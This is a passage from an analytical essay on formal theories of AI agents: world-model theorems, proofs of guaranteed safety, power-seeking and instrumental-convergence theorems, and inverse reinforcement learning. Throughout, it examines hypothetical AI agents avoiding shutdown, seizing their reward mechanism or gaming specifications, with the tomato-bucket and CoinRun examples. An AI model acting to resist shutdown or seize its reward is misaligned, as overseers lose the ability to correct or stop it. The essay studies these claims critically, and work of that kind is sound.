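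Wyeth is more willing to use abstract models to predict that a safety plan will fail than to conclude that it will work, because a successful plan has to keep working as the system becomes far more intelligent. But a predicted failure applies to a real system only if that system has the properties the prediction depends on. For example, the argument that AIXI would seize its reward mechanism gives no reason to expect the same from a network that doesn't plan to maximise reward.

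### The test of graceful failure

The practical version of Laymon's test for a theory of agents is to relax an assumption slightly, rederive the conclusion, and check whether it has changed only slightly.

Suppose action A is worth 1.00 and action B is worth 0.99. A perfect maximiser always takes A. An agent that may fall short of the best result by 0.02 can take B every time, since B is worth only 0.01 less. This small relaxation changes the conclusion about action from "always takes A" to "may never take A", but it changes the conclusion about value only from "gets 1.00" to "gets at least 0.98". The same theory can therefore pass the test for its conclusion about value and fail it for its conclusion about action.

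If an agent takes the worse of two actions with probability p, its average loss is p times the gap between their values. So an agent whose average loss is at most ε takes the worse action with probability at most ε/gap. If the gap is 0.01, an agent with an average loss of at most 0.001 can still take the worse action one time in ten. If the gap is 0.5, an agent with an average loss of at most 0.02 can take it at most 4% of the time. To predict the action, a forecaster has to know that the agent's average loss is small compared with the gap. The forecaster also has to fix the values in advance, because any behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function chosen afterwards.

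The same arithmetic applies to the prediction about seizing the reward mechanism. If seizing it is worth 1.00 and honest work is worth 0.99, an agent that may fall short of the optimal value by 0.02 could always work honestly. If honest work is worth 0.5, the agent must seize the mechanism at least 96% of the time. Power-seeking theorems that assume optimal agents need the same check.

Some assumptions are hard to relax by degrees. For example, there is no obvious halfway point between planning to maximise reward and repeating behaviour that earned reward in training. Researchers can't use the test in such cases, so they need direct evidence about which description fits the target system.

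### A theorem for imperfect agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this difficulty by stating its theorem for imperfect agents. "World model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In the theorem, it means an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a).

The environment is a Markov decision process without the reward and discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can see the full state and can get from any state to any other. People give the agent goals, each of which is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1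 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the heating problem, a warm room stays warm for an hour without heating with probability 0.8. For goals of up to 101 steps, the bound on the error is 0.057 for a perfect agent, 0.060 for an agent with δ = 0.1, and 0.080 for one that is half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. The conclusion weakens gradually as the agent gets worse, so the theorem passes the test for this assumption.

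The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, someone could tell the heating controller either to turn the heater on now and then have at most k of the next 100 unheated hours that start warm also end warm, or to leave the heater off now and have more than k of them end warm. The controller can't change the odds, so a competent one picks whichever result is more likely. When k is small, it leaves the heater off. As k rises, it switches to turning the heater on at around k = 80, so 80/100 is an estimate of the unknown probability.

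The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer anything about the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is perfect. A competent agent may also be badly wrong, in relative terms, about rare events. And the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan or that some part of the network stores it in a recognisable form.

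The researchers also tested a weaker assumption in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The estimates were still fairly accurate on average and improved with the depth of the goals the agent could handle, at about the rate in the formula. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a tiny environment.

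*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two more assumptions. It allows agents that act at random, provided δ is below ½. At δ = ½, an agent can meet the standard on these either-or goals by tossing a coin, which reveals nothing. It also allows agents that can't see the full state. Oddly, the result then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, the agent could be optimal without knowing how the world works. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

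To apply the theorem to a frontier system, someone would have to show that the system is competent in the required sense. The proof uses only a small set of goals, but they are strange counting tasks that ordinary users never set, and good results on programming tasks don't establish competence at these counting tasks. The theorem also assumes that the environment is a small, unchanging process in which every state can be reached again, and the real world doesn't fit that description.

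### Proofs about a model of the world

The same test applies to proofs that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proof is based on the world model, so the guarantee applies to the real world only as far as that model is accurate.

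Suppose a verifier proves that a drone has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its specification during a flight of 1,000 steps. If the real world also has up to a one-in-a-million chance of departing from the model at each step, the total risk can reach about one in a thousand. In general, a bound of p becomes p + Tε after T steps with an error of ε at each step. The bound grows linearly with T, but over a long flight even tiny errors in the model can add far more risk than the verifier calculated.

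Critics doubt that anyone can make the errors small enough. A proof applies to a symbolic model, and engineers have only imperfect instruments for measuring the physical world it represents. NASA's engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. This could rule out certain design errors, but not a faulty transistor or an accident during the descent. Living things are even harder to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what it does in a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A proof that a chatbot's answers won't mislead the public would need a model of how people form beliefs.

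*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model doesn't have to be complete. Its level of detail should depend on the specification and the context of use, and the model should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. For example, instead of assuming that an unheated warm room stays warm with probability 0.8, an engineer could allow any probability from 0.4 to 0.9. A controller that is safe across that range remains safe when the house becomes draughty and the probability falls to 0.5. This is a sound way to deal with uncertain numbers, but it doesn't help with effects nobody thought to include. Overestimating effects can also make the system useless. If biologists can't tell which DNA sequences are dangerous, a cautious model may forbid nearly all of them.

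Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could also be extracted from capable agents. Under their bound, guaranteeing an error of one in a million for the warm room would require even a perfect agent to handle goals with about 320 billion steps. A more efficient method by Cifuentes would still need tens of millions.

Proofs about idealised agents are most convincing when the relevant surroundings are software. Engineers can describe a computer's file permissions almost exactly, so a proof that a coding agent can't change the test files may well hold on the real machine. A proof that the agent's report won't mislead the programmer who reads it would be much weaker evidence, because engineers can't describe a person that precisely.

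## Checking the assumptions of the power-seeking theorems

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A robot can't fetch coffee or prove theorems while it is switched off, so a robot with either goal has a reason to stay on. Other proposed examples include gathering resources and information, and many writers now group all of these together as power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments for instrumental convergence in 2008 and 2012. If the idea is right, a forecaster can predict something about an agent without knowing its final goal.

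Several researchers have since proved theorems to this effect. The main dispute is whether real AI systems meet the assumptions, so judging the theorems means checking those assumptions one at a time.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power inside a Markov decision process. They take a state s and a distribution D of possible reward functions R. For each R they find V*_R(s, γ), the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from s. Power is roughly the average of these values:

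POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One switches it off, and the other takes it to a junction, from which it can go to any of three end states, A, B or C. As in the paper, being off counts as a fourth end state, S, with its own continuing reward. The agent stays for ever in the end state it reaches and keeps receiving that state's reward. The four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, the junction earns nothing, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

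There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. S has the highest reward in 6 of them, so switching off is best in those 6 and carrying on is best in the other 18. The power of being off is the average reward of S, which is 2.5. At the junction the agent can choose the best of A, B and C, which is worth 4 in 18 orders and 3 in the other 6, so the junction's power is 3.75.

The proof swaps rewards instead of listing all the orders. In any order where S is best, swapping the rewards of S and A makes A best, and swapping S with B or C gives two more orders in which carrying on is best. The resulting orders are all different, so each of the 6 orders that favour shutdown has three counterparts that don't. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearrangements of a reward function. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, the larger set gets at least as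 many votes. They conclude that for most reward functions, an optimal agent avoids being shut down if it can.

The assumption of optimality requires the check for graceful failure. The example passes because the reward for the best end state is at least 1 higher than the reward for the next best, but it would fail if the four rewards were almost equal.

The assumption about the long run matters too. Suppose the agent multiplies rewards by 0.7 for each step of delay, and that switching off takes effect one step sooner than reaching A, B or C. A reward of 4 at A, B or C is then worth only 2.8 relative to the reward at S, so the agent also switches itself off when S has a reward of 3, and shutdown is best in 12 of the 24 orders. Another theorem by Turner and colleagues holds for every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry in which the copied options also match in timing.

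### "Most" is a count

Of the 24 reward functions, 18 favour carrying on. The probability of carrying on is therefore 75% if all 24 are equally likely, but training can make some more likely than others. If it made each of the 6 that favour shutdown nine times as likely as each of the others, the weights would be 54 to 18, and the agent would switch itself off with a probability of 75%. If it made each of the 6 a tenth as likely as each of the others, the probability of shutdown would be about 3%. The theorem is true in both cases because it contains no information about training.

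Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Lead author Alexander Turner goes further in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that since most possible goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That conclusion requires weights that the theorem doesn't supply.

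The thesis also shows that the option with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, the two options have powers of 3/4 and 2/3, but the more powerful one is optimal with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3.

An option can give an agent more power and still be the worse choice under most reward functions. Suppose there are three end states, X, Y and Z, whose rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent can reach all three from one hub. It can reach only X and Y from a second hub, but one step sooner. The best of three such rewards averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so with very little discounting the first hub has more power. But the agent should go there only if Z is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it would reach the same end state one step later than it could have. The first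 hub has the higher average because it is much better under some reward functions and only slightly worse under the rest. A forecaster who knows only which option has more power therefore can't always tell which one an optimal agent will choose.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision procedure with an adjustable input, such as a reward function, is retargetable from outcome S to a larger set of outcomes if every input that leads to S can be rearranged into one that leads to the larger set. If n different rearrangements each do this for every such input, and no two of them ever produce the same input, then at least n times as many inputs lead to the larger set as to S. In the example with two buttons,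 n is 3.

Many procedures are retargetable, including some very poor ones. An agent that always picks the end state with the lowest reward switches itself off in only 6 of the 24 orders. An agent that ignores the rewards and picks an end state at random switches itself off a quarter of the time. An agent that always presses the off button, whatever the rewards, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

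The result also depends on whether rewards are attached to final outcomes or to individual moves. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible moves on the first screen. Suppose that only one of them, climbing down, avoids immediate death. If rewards are attached to final outcomes, most reward functions make the agent climb down and live. If they are attached to the moves themselves, four out of five reward functions favour another move, and the agent dies. To use this counting argument, a forecaster therefore has to know whether the agent chooses actions for their consequences.

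Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods make agents more retargetable. DQN, an older method, never learned to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards could make it prefer another room. Suppose a better method can find the key in the first room and also explore the next three rooms, where it finds a sword. Swapping the rewards for the two items then changes where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced training would, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

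Language-model agents are clearly retargetable in one respect, since a user can give the same agent a different task by changing the prompt. But the prompts people write are not an even sample of all possible rearrangements. An agent can also accept new tasks and still be inflexible about shutdown. If training has made it stop whenever an authorised person tells it to, whatever its task, it is in that respect like the agent that always presses the off button.

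### Goals that fit the training

Turner has also argued that reward is not the optimisation target. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise the argument, reward affects how a trained network behaves in new situations, but doesn't guarantee that the network will try to obtain reward. For example, a coding agent rewarded for reports without failures may have learned to read error messages and repair code without having any aim concerning the reward itself. If so, a theorem about agents that maximise a reward function doesn't apply to it, at least when that function is the training reward.

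The usual answer is that the agent may still have learned some goal, and that different rewards would have taught it different goals. Turner and Tadepalli suggest this themselves, though they call it speculation. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, turn the idea into a theorem. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

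One example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the theorem, the agent reaches a situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. Since training never tested the states ahead, rearranging their rewards doesn't affect whether a goal fits the training. If a goal favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The new goal also fits the training, but favours carrying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each set of rearrangements lead the agent to avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside. That is three quarters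 for n = 3 and 99% for n = 99.

A state counts towards n only if its discounted number of visits is more than one. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, this number is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is 3.9 for γ = 0.9 but 0.67 for γ = 0.8. A less patient agent may therefore have few states that count.

The rewards also have to be zero or more. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the two-button example it kept collecting it forever. If every other state had a negative reward, the agent would do best to shut down immediately.

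The weakest assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. CoinRun shows that training can leave more than one goal open, but not that the choice between them is random, since one goal may be easier for a network to learn. Networks also carry over what they learn to similar situations. If developers train an agent to accept shutdown in thousands of varied tasks, a goal of accepting it in a new task is surely more likely than an arbitrary alternative. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among their simplifying assumptions and call for research into how likely these are to hold.

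### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves out the details of reinforcement learning. His agents maximise expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. To represent ignorance about their goals, he draws their utilities from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no possible goal. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or outcome probabilities.

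Some of Tarsney's results are strong. If one position offers everything that another offers and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range of possible outcomes in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival often fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually get the same outcome as being off by doing nothing. But Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely have this form, since almost every action closes off some possibilities.

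He also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what such agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other three gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants one outcome and places no value on the others gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

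This problem mostly disappears when an agent can get near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find that attractive, so Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive where such power is within reach, and less useful in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and has drawbacks.

Even then, the forecaster has to know what the agent would give up by seeking power. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to the agent and a failed attempt to gain it is worth 0. If the agent's present position is worth 0.2, it should try if its chance of success is above about 20%. If its present position is worth 0.9, it should try only if the chance is above about 91%.

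Tarsney's condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. If an agent has full control of a server and its task concerns only the files there, it already has close to absolute power over everything its task is about. The result is therefore relevant to ordinary software agents, although the power at stake is then far smaller than power over humanity. Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends would each give way to anyone who asked for a different pizza, all of them have absolute power over the order. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

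### Thorstad's objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity if they succeed. According to Thorstad, the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence needs the strongest claim, and neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. As an example, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

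The informal case relies on examples of AI systems with badly specified goals. One simulated agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad replies that such systems were very simple and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

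This is weak evidence, because it is one older model's answer to a hypothetical question, and an agent with tools may not act as it says it would. Turner's thesis also points out that an AI system could know what people want without acting on it. These replies show that understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not that bad behaviour would reach the scale of the strongest claim.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they apply equally to an agent that avoids shutdown so that it can go on saving whales and to one that wants to rule the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also take resources from others. Thorstad's objection is a good one against using the theorems as proof of an existential threat, but it matters less to a company that wants to know whether its agent will stop when told to, since shutdown avoidance is the behaviour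 it cares about.

Another objection is that the count depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the off state in the two-button example becomes nine dream states, there are 12 end states, and one of the dream states has the highest reward in three quarters of the orders. Dreamland now has the majority that carrying on had before, although the agent is as harmless there as when it is off.

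A defender of the theorems can answer that an agent with goals about the outside world would value all nine dream states equally. Those states would then count as one outcome, and carrying on would again lead to more outcomes, by three to one. This answer is reasonable, but it makes an assumption about agents' goals, and the theorems were supposed to work without such assumptions.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the values it actually has. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and adding these options greatly increases the number of rearrangements in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't select his values at random from the possible rearrangements, and he thinks competent training wouldn't select an AI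 system's values that way either.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem only partly answers this, because it accounts for training but then assumes a random choice among the goals that remain. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, avoids counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, switching the agent off early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. The agent then has some incentive to avoid shutdown, provided it treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in letting people correct it. Clark accepts that an agent with this incentive may still not avoid shutdown, since the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. An agent that is unsure of its goal may even prefer to let people stop it.

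Clark also reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow analysed agents with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but no more than a 50% chance that such an agent would act to promote its own survival. Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming enough. He is right about the stakes, but somebody would still have to estimate the odds for agents with trained goals instead of random ones.

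### A ledger for language-model agents

The table lists the main assumptions behind the theorems. No single theorem needs all of them.

| Assumption | Does it hold of language-model agents? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses actions for their outcomes | Unknown; it may partly follow learned habits | Block its usual route to a result and see whether it looks for another |
| Its losses are small compared with the gap between the options | Sometimes | Compare its choices when the better option is slightly better and when it is much better |
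| All rearrangements of a goal are about equally likely | Almost certainly not, because developers train for particular behaviour | Train many copies in different ways and count the goals they pursue in new situations |
| Changing its goal or task can change its response to shutdown | Prompts change its task; its response to shutdown may not follow | Experiments on shutdown that vary the task |
| It distinguishes many outcomes that require it to stay on, but few kinds of shutdown | Plausible for some tasks | Offer it a pause, a saved copy or a permanent stop, and see whether its choice changes |
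| It gives enough weight to distant results | Unknown, and likely to vary with the task | Offer it a worse result now or a better one later |
| Training leaves its goals in new situations open | Partly; networks carry over what they learn to similar cases | Train it to accept shutdown in one setting and test it in a very different one |
| It sees the full state of a finite environment | No; it sees only its prompt and what its tools return | A theorem that works without this assumption |
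| Near-absolute power over what it cares about is within reach | It depends on its permissions and the scope of its goals | Check what the agent can control, and test whether its goals extend beyond the task |

The theorems support only two of the six strengths of claim. The first is that an agent could avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it survival as a goal. The second is a claim about conditions and a mechanism. If an agent plans towards an outcome that it can reach only by staying on, prefers that outcome to the result of being off, and sees no benefit in obeying a shutdown order, it will avoid shutdown when it gives up little by doing so. A developer would still need evidence that a particular agent meets those conditions.

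The claim that shutdown avoidance will increase as agents become more capable is weaker. Turner and Tadepalli give a reason to expect it, but better training could also make agents more reliable at stopping when told to. The theorems can't be used to estimate how often agents will avoid shutdown, because a share of possible goals is not a share of real cases. For the same reason, they don't set an upper limit on that rate or show that an agent will never avoid shutdown. To forecast the rate, developers would have to measure how often their agents face a conflict between finishing a task and being switched off, and what the agents do when that happens.

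## Finding the other descriptions that fit the same behaviour

Many of the assumptions behind the power-seeking theorems concern an agent's goals, which researchers have to infer from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this mathematically, working backwards from a policy to a reward function that would explain it. Research in this field shows how many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and when their differences matter for a forecast.

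### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants. The planner is the rule that turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the agent's policy π, and a planner p and reward function R fit that policy if p(R) = π.

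Suppose an agent always chooses A over B. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Values | Why the agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest value | A = 1, B = 0 | It wants A and gets it |
| Takes the option with the lowest value | A = 0, B = 1 | It wants B but always acts against its own wishes |
| Takes A whatever the values are | A = 0, B = 0 | It has a fixed habit and wants nothing |

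Any reward function can fit any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. This is a serious problem for an assistant that tries to learn people's wishes by watching them. Whatever the assistant does, the behaviour it has seen fits some reward function under which the assistant's shortfall from the best result is at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

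Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out the other descriptions. Suppose it also chooses A over C and C over B. A maximiser with values of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B would do this, but so would a minimiser with values of −2, −1 and 0. Reversing both the planner and the values leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment. A habit can fit too, if it is detailed enough to cover each new choice. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, so further observation would add no information.

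Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the habit or the minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The habit requires only that description and a short instruction to ignore all values, which makes it almost as simple as any explanation can be. The minimiser requires only two more minus signs than the maximiser.

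The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what they wanted would have to specify how strong this bias is for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation is longer but don't prove it, and its length also depends on the programming language used to write it.

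They conclude that an observer needs a "normative assumption" about what the agent is likely to want, or what counts as acting sensibly, and that observation alone can't supply it. For example, the observer might assume that people usually choose what they want when the choice is easy and they have time to think. People largely agree about one another's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

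The ambiguity is less serious for a forecaster than for the assistant. The maximiser and the minimiser make the same choices everywhere, so a forecaster who only wants to predict those choices can ignore the difference. It would matter if somebody changed the agent's planning ability but not its values, or the reverse. For example, if training made the minimiser a competent planner but left its values alone, it would start choosing B. The habit is a more important rival, because a real observer has seen only part of the policy. In an unfamiliar situation, a maximiser would look for a way to get A, while an agent with a habit might do anything.

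### What remains open when the planner is known

An observer who knows the planner can rule out most reward functions, but not all of them. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state. An agent that maximises R also maximises

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Computer scientists call this change "potential shaping". It doesn't change the best policy because the added terms cancel over time. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′, then loses Φ(s′) at the next step, which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′). Only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state, and this term is the same for every policy.

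Suppose a coding agent has a discount factor of 0.9, and Φ is 0 while a test fails and 10 once it passes. Shaping then adds 9 to the reward for repairing the code and subtracts 1 at every later step. The discounted sum of the later losses is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, which cancels the gain. An observer who watches the agent repair the code can't tell whether its rewards include these extra terms.

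Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes. These are potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. As an example of the third, an action with two equally likely results could earn 1 for either result, or 2 for one and nothing for the other.

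An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about how strongly it prefers one action to another than a perfect agent can. A perfect maximiser always takes A, whether A is better than B by 0.01 or by 0.5. Many researchers instead assume "Boltzmann rationality", in which the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β controls how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 10, the agent takes A 52% of the time if the gap is 0.01, and 99% of the time if it is 0.5.

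The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that it is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new environment. The action that earned 2 or nothing was worth 1 on average, the same as the action that always earned 1. If the probability of earning 2 rises to 0.9, the first action is worth 1.8 and the second is still worth 1. An observer who inferred the wrong one of these reward functions would have predicted the old behaviour perfectly, but might predict the new behaviour incorrectly.

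### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, nobody knows the planner exactly. Suppose an observer believes that the coding agent's discount factor is 0.90 when it is really 0.89. The observer thinks that shaping with a factor of 0.90 makes no difference, so it might infer a reward function that includes it. With the true factor, the added terms no longer cancel. If Φ is 0 for a failing test and 1,000 for a passing one, they leave a false bonus of about 91 for repairing the code. Φ can be as large as we like, so a small error in the discount factor can produce a very large error in the rewards.

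Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all the usual models of behaviour. Any error in the discount factor or the environment's transition probabilities, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. An error in β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. An agent that chooses A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to one that does so 49.9% of the time, but if both are Boltzmann-rational, the first prefers A and the second prefers B. An observer would need a very large sample to tell them apart.

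These results describe the worst case. An observer who can rule out strange reward functions in advance may do much better. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. An inferred goal can therefore still be useful for forecasting.

### Treating a system as if it were an agent

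The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different approach to goals, based on how we predict a system's behaviour. We take the "intentional stance" when we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the "physical stance" when we work from the laws that govern its parts. On this view, we can usefully treat a chess program as wanting to win without first settling whether it really wants anything.

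Several researchers have tried to make this precise. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) set out when a machine whose internal workings are fully known can be interpreted as solving a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process. This is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state and has to estimate it from what it observes. An observer assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states, and two conditions must hold. When an input changes the internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief. And the machine's output must always be the best action for its current belief.

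One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The observer reads this number as the probability that a hidden condition is present. The machine produces output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.5, so the output is 2. In the problem the observer attributes to the machine, this output makes the probability of the condition 0.45 at the next step. The machine then receives input 1, which has a probability of 0.9 if the condition is present and 0.4 if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648, and the machine's internal number does change to 0.648.

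The beliefs must be consistent, but they need not be correct. The machine's real surroundings might contain no hidden condition, and the machine never receives the rewards in the attributed problem. The definition also requires exact use of Bayes' rule, so it excludes systems that only approximate it and is unlikely to cover language models.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) interprets a system using only its behaviour. Each interpretation attributes to the system an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance that success happens at least once.

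Every system has at least one permissible reading, though it may be trivial. For instance, if a reading makes success impossible whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good and the reading predicts nothing. A reading is more informative if the observed behaviour is the only best behaviour under it. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such a reading if and only if it doesn't act at random. To construct one, they imagine an environment in which the system permanently loses any chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour.

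Several combinations of beliefs and goals can also make sense of the same system. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. An agent that needs only one success should choose B, because it has nothing left to gain in X. An observer who sees it choose B could say that it believes it is in Y, or that it thinks it is more likely in X but no longer cares what happens there.

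The theory doesn't yet determine which reading is best. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour alone can distinguish agents from non-agents. They suspect that limits on memory and computation might help to rank the readings. A reading is useful for forecasting only if it predicts something the observer hasn't already built into it.

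### Does all behaviour maximise something?

Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. Some writers on AI conclude that very capable agents will look like utility maximisers, because an agent with inconsistent choices would keep losing things it values. Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments, and they are disputed.

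Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this conclusion rules out nothing, because any agent can be described as maximising some utility function. Even a robot that only twitches is a perfect utility maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to every complete history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it would have done, and 0 to all other histories. This is the same method as constructing an environment in which any other behaviour leads to failure.

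The objection works only if utility can depend on the whole history. Suppose an agent pays $1 to exchange A for B, $1 to exchange B for C, and $1 to exchange C for A. It now has A again and $3 less. If utility depends only on what the agent owns, and more money has higher utility, then no utility function fits all three exchanges, because it would have to assign higher utility to owning A with $3 less than to owning A with the original amount. A utility function over histories can fit them, for instance by giving a high value to trading.

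Both sides are therefore right about different claims. "This agent maximises some utility function" rules out no behaviour, but "this agent maximises a utility function that depends only on what it owns" could be false. The observer has to choose the restriction and, as with a normative assumption, justify it. The restriction can also be too strict. Skalse and Abate cite their earlier examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

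### Utility functions fitted to language models

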